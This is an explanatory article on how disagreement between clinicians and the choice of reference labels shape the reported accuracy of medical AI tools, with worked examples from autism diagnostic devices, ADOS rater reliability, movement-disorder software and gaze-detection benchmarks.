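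This lead still leaves room for many mistakes. In nearly all cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict, and about 22% of pairs disagreed. When a pair disagrees, a grader matches one of the two physicians whatever its verdict, so its agreement on those cases is always 50%. Suppose a grader's raw agreement with the physicians equals their own 78%. The disputed cases contribute 11 percentage points, and the other 67 must come from the 78% of cases on which the physicians agreed. The grader therefore contradicts both physicians in about one in seven of those cases. A third physician would do so about as often, if the three were equally good. A model that matches physicians in this sense is as good as one of them, and where two physicians agree, their joint verdict is usually better evidence than the model's.

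Two models that agree with physicians to a similar degree can also grade quite differently. *MeditronFO* compares Gemma's grades for one chatbot with the GPT-4.1 grades that OpenAI had published. Gemma's were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had validated. Some of the gap may come from differences between the test runs. Even so, a developer who changed graders halfway through a project could mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

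Agreement between clinicians is sometimes a low standard for a model to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an evaluation in which a jury of language models reached an ICC of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between the clinicians. Both values are "poor" by Koo and Li's guidelines.

### Testing only on agreed cases

Some developers deal with doubtful labels by testing only on cases on which the experts agree. This improves the labels. If two clinicians are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 68% of clips and are right about 94% of those. A perfect model's score would rise from 80% to 94%.

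Experts tend to agree about easy cases, so excluding the cases they dispute can make a test easier. Suppose they agree on 70 of 100 clips, and a model is right about 90% of these and 60% of the rest. Its accuracy is 81% on all the clips and 90% on the agreed ones. The higher score may be due to cleaner labels, easier cases or both.

*Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* reports results for six versions of the reference, which shows how much the results depend on it. The software was trained on videos of 21 adult patients and four healthy adults, and tested on 12 children. Five experts each judged which of eight movement disorders each child had, giving 96 labels per expert. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 overall, but it was 0.82 for chorea (brief, irregular movements) and only 0.21 for athetosis (slow, writhing ones). It was 0.10 or lower for stereotypies,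 tremor and tics, each of which a majority of the experts saw in at most one child. One expert saw athetosis in two children and another saw it in eight.

In three versions of the reference, a disorder counted as present if at least three, at least four or all five experts had reported it, and as absent otherwise. As the threshold rose, the share of labels marked "present" fell from 29.2% to 22.9% and then 18.8%. The other three versions used the same thresholds for "present", but counted a disorder as absent only if no expert had reported it. The developers excluded the labels in between from the test, which left 78.1% of the labels at the lowest threshold and 67.7% at the highest.

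The software missed many disorders at first, so the developers adjusted its decision rules using data from five of the children and tested both versions on the other seven. The scores in the table measure the overlap between the software's list of disorders and the experts' list, as in the related study by Cif and colleagues.

| Experts needed for "present" | Too few votes counts as absent: original | Too few votes counts as absent: adjusted | Too few votes left out: original | Too few votes left out: adjusted |
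|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least three** | 0.548 | 0.633 | 0.548 | 0.714 |
| **At least four** | 0.536 | 0.655 | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| **All five** | 0.655 | 0.512 | 0.679 | 0.762 |

The adjusted software's answers stayed the same, but its score ranged from 0.512 to 0.786 depending on how the experts' votes were turned into reference labels. It reported 18 disorders in the seven children. Five of these were false alarms when three votes were enough for "present". Nine were false alarms when all five votes were required, because a disorder that four experts had seen then counted as absent. When disputed labels were left out, two were false alarms. The choice of reference also affects which version scores better, since the original software scored higher than the adjusted version under the five-vote rule.

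The developers argue that the gains from adjusting the software did not depend on the least reliable labels, because the gains persisted when those labels were removed. The table supports this. But the 0.786 figure may not describe how the software would perform in a clinic, where the disputed cases also need an answer. Much of the test was also easy, because every child had dystonia, which involves sustained muscle contractions. A program that always reported dystonia and nothing else would get 82% of the labels right under the three-vote rule, compared with 80% for the original software and 84% for the adjusted version. With only seven children, one unusual child could change any of these averages considerably.

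### Eye tracking and the experts' own doubt

Jones and colleagues tested software on a much larger sample in *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023). An eye tracker records where a child looks while watching videos of social scenes, and the software predicts from this whether the child is autistic. The researchers enrolled 499 children aged 16 to 30 months at six specialist centres in the United States and obtained usable recordings from 475. Specialists diagnosed each child by standardised methods without seeing the eye-tracking result, and the staff who ran the eye tracker did not know the diagnosis.

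The specialists also recorded whether they were certain. The FDA (2025), the US regulator of medical devices, has published the counts for all the children and for those with a certain diagnosis. Subtracting one set from the other gives the results for the uncertain ones:

| Children | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 475** | 71.0% (157 of 221) | 80.7% (205 of 254) | 76% |
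| **335 with a certain diagnosis** | 78.0% (117 of 150) | 85.4% (158 of 185) | 82% |
| **140 with an uncertain diagnosis** | 56% (40 of 71) | 68% (47 of 69) | 62% |

For the uncertain group, agreement is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The device, the specialists or both must be less accurate for these children. If the certain diagnoses were all correct and the device were just as accurate for the uncertain children, the agreement formula implies that the specialists were right about only 69% of them. If the specialists were right about all of them, the device was right about only 62%. Both are probably less accurate for this group, because a child whose behaviour is ambiguous to a specialist may well look at the videos in an ambiguous way too. Diagnosing the same children again a year or two later would help to separate the two explanations.

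The figures for children whose specialists were certain of the diagnosis better reflect the device's own performance, because fewer errors in the reference diagnoses distort them. But a paediatrician who has just met a child cannot know whether a specialist would be certain, and specialists were unsure about 29% of the children in this trial. The figures for all 475 children are therefore a better guide to how well the device's results will match a later specialist diagnosis. They are also lower than those from earlier work on the method. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* reports sensitivities of 81.9% and 80.6% in two studies with a total of 1,089 children.

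Besides giving a yes or no, the device measures social disability on a graded scale, and its scores had a correlation of 0.75, ignoring the sign, with the specialists' assessments. A graded score may suit a spectrum better than two categories do, because it does not force a child near the boundary into one of them.

### What the FDA accepts as a reference standard

The FDA's general advice is in its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which it still lists as final. The guidance uses STARD's definition of a reference standard and leaves the choice of the best available method to opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators. If no standard exists, a panel of experts may construct one, ideally before the study begins and always without using the new test's results. If that is impossible, a manufacturer should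 report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculations are identical, but the terms do not imply that the study measured accuracy. The guidance notes that two tests "could agree and both be wrong", and that enlarging a study does not reduce bias from errors in the reference.

For autism, the FDA accepts specialists' diagnosis as the reference standard and lets manufacturers report sensitivity and specificity against it. It created a category for autism diagnosis aids in 2021, when it authorised Cognoa's software, now called Canvas Dx. Innolitics, which republishes FDA documents, reproduces the decision in *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*. Manufacturers must test such a device against "a reference method of diagnosis and assessment of patient behavioral symptomology", and the label must state that it is not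 a stand-alone diagnostic. The requirements do not oblige manufacturers to publish how often the diagnosing specialists agreed.

Accepting specialists' diagnosis is reasonable, since no biological test exists and the device is meant to help clinicians reach this diagnosis. But it limits what a trial can show about any device. In the DSM-5 field trials, kappa for autism was 0.69. If half of the children in a trial are autistic and clinicians make independent errors, a kappa of 0.69 means each clinician is right about 92% of the time. Even a perfect device would score only about 92% against one clinician's diagnosis.

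Cognoa's trial used up to three specialists per child. The first examined the child in a filmed session and was not to state any conclusion during it. The second reviewed the video and the child's medical history. If the two disagreed, a third reviewed the case and the majority decided. Stopping once two specialists agree produces the same label as asking all three, with fewer reviews, but it doesn't show whether the third would have dissented.

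A device's conditions of use can change without a new trial. The FDA originally cleared the eye tracker, sold as EarliPoint, for specialised developmental centres. In March 2025 it dropped this restriction on the basis of the same trial data, although every child in the trial had been at a specialist centre. The FDA has also listed guidance on AI-enabled device software among the documents to finalise.

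### Scoring devices that may give no result

Canvas Dx combines questionnaires from a caregiver and a clinician with an analyst's review of home videos. It reports a positive result, a negative result or, if the information is insufficient, no result. The trial compared it with the specialists' diagnoses of 425 children:

| Device | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 63 | 15 | 78 |
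| **Negative** | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| **No result** | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| **Total** | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The published sensitivity and specificity count only the children who received a result. Among those children, the device identified 63 of the 64 who were autistic (98.4%) and ruled out autism in 56 of the 71 who were not (78.9%). When children without a result are included, it identified 52% of the 122 autistic children and ruled out autism in only 18% of the children who were not autistic.

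A parent whose child has a negative result can take comfort from the fact that the specialists agreed with 56 of the 57 negative results. A clinic considering whether to buy the software needs to know that it gave no result for 68% of the children. A text can confuse readers when it mixes figures that include children without a result with figures that exclude them. In its news release, the FDA gave the false positives as 15 out of 303 children (5%), but calculated accuracy only for children who had received a result. Among those children, the false positive rate was 21%.

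Withholding a result is often better than guessing, and a clinician who is unsure would also ask for more information. But a developer can raise almost any score by making the software abstain more often, so the score means little without the share of cases it covers. The STARD guideline asks researchers to state how they handled indeterminate results from both the test and the reference standard, as the EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* explains.

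On 5 March 2026 the FDA cleared EarliPoint for children up to the age of seven, with a new "borderline" output for scores close to the threshold. The summary in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* covers two trials with 1,064 children in all, but the analysis leaves out 252 about whom specialists were uncertain. Among the other 812, sensitivity is 69.0% (272 of 394) if a borderline score counts as negative. If the 136 children with borderline scores are also left out, sensitivity rises to 80.2% (272 of 339), although the device detected the same 272 autistic children, and specificity falls from 84.9% to 81.3%. The analysis without borderline scores therefore covers 676 children, or 64% of those in the trials.

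A borderline score is weak evidence either way, as the name suggests, since about 14% of the autistic children and 19% of the others received one. The summary also argues that the trial procedures worked well because the specialists' rate of uncertainty was 23.7%, compared with 29.5% and 40% in published studies. The lower rate could equally reflect clearer cases or more confident clinicians, who may still have been wrong.

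The share of definite results from Canvas Dx has changed since the trial. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, puts it at 63% in routine use. Specialists or other evidence confirmed 92.4% of the positive results, compared with 81% in the trial. This does not prove that the software became more accurate, because the confirmed share rises whenever autism is more common among the children tested. Innolitics' *Canvas Dx* describes a plan the FDA approved in April 2025, which lets Cognoa retrain the model and move its thresholds to produce more definite results without applying again each time.

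According to *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, the report clinicians receive now grades each indeterminate result as a low, moderate or high likelihood of autism. These grades need to be tested separately, because the published sensitivity and specificity exclude every child who receives one.

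## Making the judgement easier to agree on

Besides recording raters' disagreement in soft labels, developers can change the task to reduce it. They can train raters to follow a manual, ask a narrower question, use a performance test instead of raters, or have software record behaviour and leave the judgement to a clinician. Any of these changes may also alter what the label measures.

### Training raters to a common standard

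The best-known manual for observing social behaviour is the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), now in its second edition. An examiner leads a child through planned activities, then scores about 30 items, such as eye contact and shared enjoyment, usually from 0 (no sign of autism) to 2 (definite signs). The sum of 14 or 15 of these scores places the child above or below a cut-off. The result is a classification, not a diagnosis, as the University of Washington's *ADOS-2 Workshops FAQs* point out.

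Researchers who use the ADOS must first show that they score as a trainer does. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), they take two courses and must then agree with the trainer on at least 80% of scores on six administrations, both for all the items and for those that count towards the classification. UCSF also recommends that two examiners independently score one in every five to ten later administrations, because even very skilled clinicians drift in how they score.

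The requirements for clinical use are lower. UCSF doesn't require this certification, and the British course described in Hogrefe's *ADOS-2* lasts two days. Hogrefe tells all users to maintain 80% reliability but awards its certificate for reaching 50% on a single film.

Two examiners who both meet the 80% standard can still disagree often. Suppose each item has three possible scores, and each examiner matches the trainer on 80% of items. If they make errors independently and choose either wrong score equally often, they agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2²/2 = 66% of items. Two examiners who match the trainer on only half of the items would agree on 37.5%, barely more than the 33% expected from random scores.

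In *The objectivity of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS)*, Zander, Willfors and colleagues (2015) measured agreement among ordinary users. Fourteen psychologists and a paediatrician from 13 Swedish clinics scored films of 40 children and adolescents, with five raters for each film. Three of the 15 were certified trainers. The others had taken a two-and-a-half-day basic course, which includes no formal check of reliability, and their experience varied widely.

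The study compares their scores with those of a research team of 12 certified examiners, who had worked with the developers of the ADOS and met every week to discuss their scoring. The research team's exact agreement on individual items ranged from 77% to 100%. In the clinics, median exact agreement was between 60% and 65%, depending on the module (the version of the ADOS for a given age and level of speech). The table shows four items from Module 1, for children with little speech, and Module 2, for those who speak in phrases.

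| Item | Module 1: research team | Module 1: clinics | Module 2: research team | Module 2: clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unusual eye contact** | 100% | 82% | 93% | 80% |
| **Response to joint attention** | 100% | 70% | 96% | 78% |
| **Initiation of joint attention** | 98% | 53% | 85% | 50% |
| **Shared enjoyment** | 91% | 42% | 78% | 60% |

Zander and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the clinicians' reliability on items was in the same range as the research team's. They base this on a coefficient similar to the ICC, with medians from 0.74 to 0.83 across the four modules. But that coefficient describes the average of several raters, whereas the research team's weighted kappas, with medians from 0.60 to 0.78, compare one rater with another. With five raters per film, the Spearman–Brown formula converts 0.74 to about 0.36 for a single clinician, and 0.83 to about 0.49. These lower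 figures are more relevant when a child sees only one examiner.

The clinicians agreed 74.5% of the time on whether a child was above the cut-off, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. The study also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 for the same classifications, but with 74.5% agreement, that would imply chance agreement of only 18%. Raters who place about 70% of children above the cut-off would agree nearly 60% of the time by chance, so 0.38 is more credible. In *Adapting and validating the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule Version 2*, which adapts the ADOS for deaf children, pairs of trained clinicians reached a similar kappa of 0.47 on the overall score.

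Members of the research team agreed on 81% to 93% of classifications when their sample included milder diagnoses. Better training probably explains part of the gap between the team and the Swedish clinics, but the clinics also had harder cases. The clinics' raters classified 10 of 13 children with autistic disorder consistently, but only 2 of 9 with PDD-NOS, a milder diagnosis in the older manual, and 2 of 8 with ADHD. Without the PDD-NOS and ADHD cases, agreement rose to 86%. To separate the effect of training from that of the sample, certified and ordinary examiners would have to score the same films.

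Written criteria seem to help inexperienced clinicians most. Zander and colleagues cite a field trial in which inexperienced clinicians' kappa for autism rose from 0.34 to 0.59 when they used the criteria in the DSM-IV, the manual of the time. Experienced clinicians reached at least 0.84 with or without them.

Training requires courses and double scoring, and certification still cannot detect a mistake that trainers share, because it measures agreement with a trainer. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* notes that ADOS scores may be open to bias because a clinician assigns them. If trainers passed on such a bias, certified examiners would agree just as well.

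Standardised instruments can also classify the same person differently. Perez-Benavides, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Assessment Reliability in Clinical Phenotyping and Biomarker Research for Autism*, compared ADOS classifications with those from a standardised interview with parents. At common cut-offs, the classifications matched for 68% to 79% of participants in three datasets, but kappa was only 0.03 to 0.11. Most participants were likely to be autistic, which lowers kappa, and a parent's account of a childhood is different evidence from an hour of observed play. Some participants' classifications therefore depend on which instrument is chosen, not only on who rates them, though the result doesn't show that either instrument is wrong.

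Clinicians also have to decide what standardised scores mean. Psychiatric News describes a large study in which expert autism centres collected standardised measures and then made their own diagnoses. The centres differed in how much weight they gave to verbal IQ and language level, and in the cut-offs they used.

Even so, training can remove disagreement caused by unclear instructions, and a written standard, unlike a clinician's private one, is open to criticism. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study spent 90 minutes on calibration, which is brief compared with ADOS certification, so their continued disagreement is weak evidence of what longer training could achieve.

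### Asking a narrower question

Raters often agree better on what a child did than on why. In *Play-Based Naturalistic Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Intervention*, a study of children who use communication aids, two trained observers coded the same 12 sessions. They agreed 99.5% of the time on how a child communicated, but 83% of the time on the purpose, and in one session only 60%. However, these percentages are not corrected for chance, and observers would easily agree on how a child communicated if the child nearly always did so in one way.

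The OPEN dataset of cardiac patients shows a similar difference. Its three annotators, whom the paper does not describe as clinicians, practised on one recorded class and received feedback before they began. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for whether a patient was on task and 0.57 for emotional state, which had four categories (bored, calm/satisfied, confused/frustrated and motivated/excited). Abedi and colleagues say agreement was lower for emotional state because emotion is subjective and there were more categories.

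The real gap may be smaller, because Fleiss' kappa for the same ratings was 0.83 for behaviour and 0.71 for emotion. When three people label every second using unordered categories, alpha and Fleiss' kappa should be almost identical, so the alpha for emotion was probably calculated as if the categories were points on a scale. Both coefficients also include "Not-Visible" as a category, and annotators can easily agree that a patient is off camera.

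Alpha for the final label, "Engaged" or "Not-Engaged", was 0.81, but the emotional ratings barely affected that label. Under the rule that chooses the most frequent state, 4,621 of the 10,956 ten-second units were off task and 4,648 were "Not-Engaged", so boredom changed the label of only 27 units, or about one in 400. The annotators did not rate the cognitive part of engagement, so the label measures on-task behaviour and almost nothing else.

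That may be enough for a clinic that wants to know whether patients are watching the class, but it is not enough for a clinician who wants to notice a patient losing interest before he stops watching. Abedi and colleagues published the behavioural and emotional ratings separately, so other researchers can combine them differently, but the dataset contains few examples of boredom or confusion to learn from.

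### Seven concepts in psychiatric interviews

Frumosu and colleagues divided behaviour into seven concepts and tested which of them software could score. Their 74 clips, each 30 seconds long, came from interviews with 25 young people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 12 without it. Two mental health professionals scored each concept from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The software used existing programs to measure facial expression, gaze and movement, and combined the results by fixed formulas rather than learning from the professionals' scores.

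The researchers counted two scores as agreeing if they were no more than one point apart. By that rule, the professionals agreed with each other 64% of the time on gaze and between 79% and 93% of the time on the other concepts. On negative emotion, activity and anxiety, the software's scores agreed with the professionals' scores about as well as the professionals' scores agreed with each other. The software did somewhat worse on attention and positive emotion, and failed on gaze and vocalisation, where its agreement with the professionals ranged from 32% to 52%.

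The one-point rule is generous, because two people who picked at random from the nine possible scores would agree 48% of the time. The software's results for gaze and vocalisation were therefore no better than chance. Its good results are also hard to interpret without knowing how the scores were spread. A program that always gave a 1 for negative emotion would count as agreeing with every score up to 2, which could cover most of the clips if few of the young people cried or shouted.

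The formula for attention shows how a measurable definition can replace the intended one. For the professionals, a young person was attentive if he or she focused on the interview, cooperated and gave relevant answers. The software calculated attention from two other scores, each expressed as a percentage:

Anxiety = (activity + fear or disgust) / 2

Attention = ((100 − activity) + (100 − anxiety)) / 2

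Substituting the first formula into the second gives:

Attention = 100 − 0.75 × activity − 0.25 × (fear or disgust)

Three quarters of the deduction for inattention depends on movement, so a boy who fidgets but answers every question would score lower than one who sits still and daydreams. The software had no access to what anyone said, so it could not check whether an answer was relevant.

Frumosu and colleagues also calculated agreement without gaze and vocalisation, and they state why they removed these concepts. The professionals' average agreement rose from 83% to 87%, and the software's two agreement figures with them rose from 66% to 79% and from 76% to 85%. But neither the raters nor the software had improved, and the remaining score no longer covers where a young person looks or how much they speak.

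### When higher agreement makes a label worse

Statisticians have a simple formula for this trade-off. Let *r* be the reliability of a label and *q* the correlation that it would have with the construct if raters made no random errors. The actual correlation between label and construct is then:

Correlation = *q* × √*r*

Clinicians can rate a child's engagement broadly, using everything they see and hear, or record only whether the child looks at the other person. The broad rating is less reliable but closer to what they want to know.

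| | Reliability of one rater (*r*) | Correlation without rater error (*q*) | Actual correlation, one rater | Actual correlation, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad rating** | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| **Looks at the other person** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The broad rating is the better measure of engagement, but a developer applying the usual reliability thresholds would reject it and accept the narrow one. Adding raters increases the broad rating's advantage, because averaging reduces random error but does not capture the aspects of engagement that the narrow definition leaves out.

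Narrowing the question is worthwhile if the narrower label still captures most of the construct. With one rater, the narrow label in this example is better than the broad one if *q* is above 0.60. Developers cannot calculate *q* directly, but they could, for example, test which label better predicts a child's language a year later.

The formula also assumes that all the clinicians have the same construct in mind. If a manual defined joint attention by gaze alone, trained raters would probably all grade the child with the toy aeroplane "Poor". The coefficient would rise because the manual used the same criterion as the pathologist who relied on gaze, and her colleague's objection would no longer appear in the data. A developer may have good reason to choose one clinician's definition over another's, but should report that choice. Developers can find out what a definition leaves out by showing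 clinicians a sample of the labels it produces and asking which ones they would reject.

### Replacing the rater with a performance test

A computerised test needs no rater. The 2026 preprint *Establishing Objective Ground-Truth for Pediatric ADHD Engagement* criticises human labels as subjective and biased, and instead derives labels for 21 children from their performance on the IVA-2, a test of sustained attention. In the test's original version, described in Millisecond's *Integrated Visual and Auditory Continuous Performance Test (IVA-CPT)*, the computer shows or speaks a "1" or a "2" every second and a half. The child must respond to each 1 and ignore each 2.

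The preprint uses these responses to calculate a continuous engagement score and to label short periods of the test. It reports that eye gaze was the most useful single source of information for models trained to predict the labels from video of the child. The advantages of this method are that the same responses always produce the same label, the timing is exact, and no clinician's strictness affects the result.

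But a child can perform well or badly for reasons other than engagement. Slow reactions or poor hearing would lower the score of a child who was trying hard, and a bored child might still score well if they found the task easy. The test is also unlike ordinary life. *Advancing ecological validity and clinical utility in virtual reality-based continuous performance test* reports that researchers have questioned how useful such tests are for diagnosis and how well they reflect real situations. A model trained on test performance might not recognise whether the girl who pushes a toy car while her father makes engine noises is engaged with him, because their play has no 1s and 2s for her to respond to.

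Labels for short periods also rest on very little evidence. At one number every 1.5 seconds, a 15-second period contains only ten numbers, some of which require no response, so one or two lapses could change the label.

As evidence of validity, the preprint reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97 against the test's official clinical scales. This means that if one case is drawn at random from each of two groups, the score ranks the pair correctly 97% of the time. However, the official scales and the new score come from the same test, so if a child misses several numbers because of a noise in the corridor, both will fall. Their agreement shows that the new score summarises the test much as the official scales do, but it is largely circular as evidence that the score measures engagement.

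If engagement explained half of the variance in test performance, two scores calculated from the same responses could correlate almost perfectly with each other but each correlate with engagement at only about 0.71, the square root of one half. The preprint's internal reliability of 0.84 doesn't show that the test measures engagement either, because a test can also measure reaction speed consistently.

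The score also differed between groups of children with more and less severe ADHD. This difference would be independent evidence if clinicians had formed the groups without using the test, but it would support the score more as a measure of ADHD severity than of engagement. A stronger check would compare the score with evidence from outside the test, such as teachers' ratings of the same children or trained observers' records of a lesson.

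Performance labels are still useful for a narrower purpose. Software that detects when a child stops responding to a computer task could help researchers discard unusable recordings, and the child's test performance is close to the right ground truth for that. Problems arise when a developer calls the software's output "engagement" and applies it to play or therapy.

### Recording observations and leaving the judgement to a clinician

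Shi and Choo advise developers to build software that describes behaviour and leaves the clinician to judge it. Developers of such software do not need a label for engagement, but they still need reliable labels for the behaviour it describes.

Deng, Kosloski and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Gaze Target Detection in Young Autistic Children*, built a system that identifies what a child is looking at. Trained annotators marked the target of the child's gaze in 16,582 frames from 59 recordings. Two of them independently marked a sample of 800 frames, with a kappa of 0.757 for the type of target. The published counts for frames with a target give a kappa of about 0.83 for whether the child was looking at a face, which suggests that the annotators agreed well on the observation that matters most to clinicians. They rarely agreed on looks at other parts of a person's body.

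Such looks at faces occurred in only 6.6% of frames, so a program that never reported one would be right 93.4% of the time. Deng and colleagues therefore added a separate component for social gaze. Without it, a model tends to miss these looks, and a clinician who relied on its record would underestimate how sociable the child was.

Current software also has trouble with observations that connect two people. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,208 short clips of young children, most of them with adults. Its questions are about specific cues because broad concepts such as engagement are "debated even among experts". The best model averaged 88.5% on questions about age, location and activity, compared with 82.1% for humans. On whether two people were attending to the same thing, humans scored 93.2%, the best general model 62.0%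 and a specialised gaze model 64.7%. The researchers tested open models and smaller commercial ones, so the strongest current models may do better.

The same paper describes a programme that coaches parents by showing them film of their own supportive moments with their child. A trained editor chooses the clips and writes the descriptions, and the researchers tested whether a model could draft those descriptions. Using only the picture, the better of two models captured about 16% of the details in the editor's account of what the child did and 12% in the account of how the adult responded. Adding sound raised the figure for the adult's response to about 26%, so an editor would still have to write most of the text.

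Even a perfectly accurate record influences the clinician's judgement, because someone has to decide what goes into it. Huynh and colleagues chose about 80% of their clips because software had detected two people looking at each other or at the same object. This is a sensible way to find social moments for a benchmark, but a clinical tool that used the same rule would tend to leave out moments when a child talks to her father without looking up. A clinician who gives most weight to speech would then lack evidence she needs, while one who judges by gaze would not notice the gap. The coaching programme selects clips to encourage parents, so a clinician who saw only those clips would probably form too favourable a view of the family.

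Selecting clips can also make clinicians agree for the wrong reason. If two of them see the same five clips from an hour of play, they have less chance to notice different things. Their agreement would rise even if the clips misrepresented the hour.

*Objective measurement of social gaze and smile behaviors in children* gives some idea of how much a record of a few behaviours can leave out. During the ADOS, the examiner and the parent wore camera glasses that measured how often 66 preschool children looked and smiled at them. These measurements explained about 15% of the variance in clinicians' scores for social difficulties. Some of the other 85% is rater error, and 61 of the children were autistic, which narrows the range of scores. But the clinicians also considered gestures, speech and responses to other people, which a record of gaze and smiles leaves out.

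Clinicians are selective too, whenever they take notes or look away, and nobody can check what they missed. Software can at least apply a published rule and link every entry to the full recording. It could also add a few randomly chosen moments, so that the clinician sees some of what the rule leaves out. Developers could measure the effect of selection by giving some clinicians the full recording and others only the software's record. If the two groups judge the same children differently, the record has left out something that matters, even if the clinicians within each group agree with each other.
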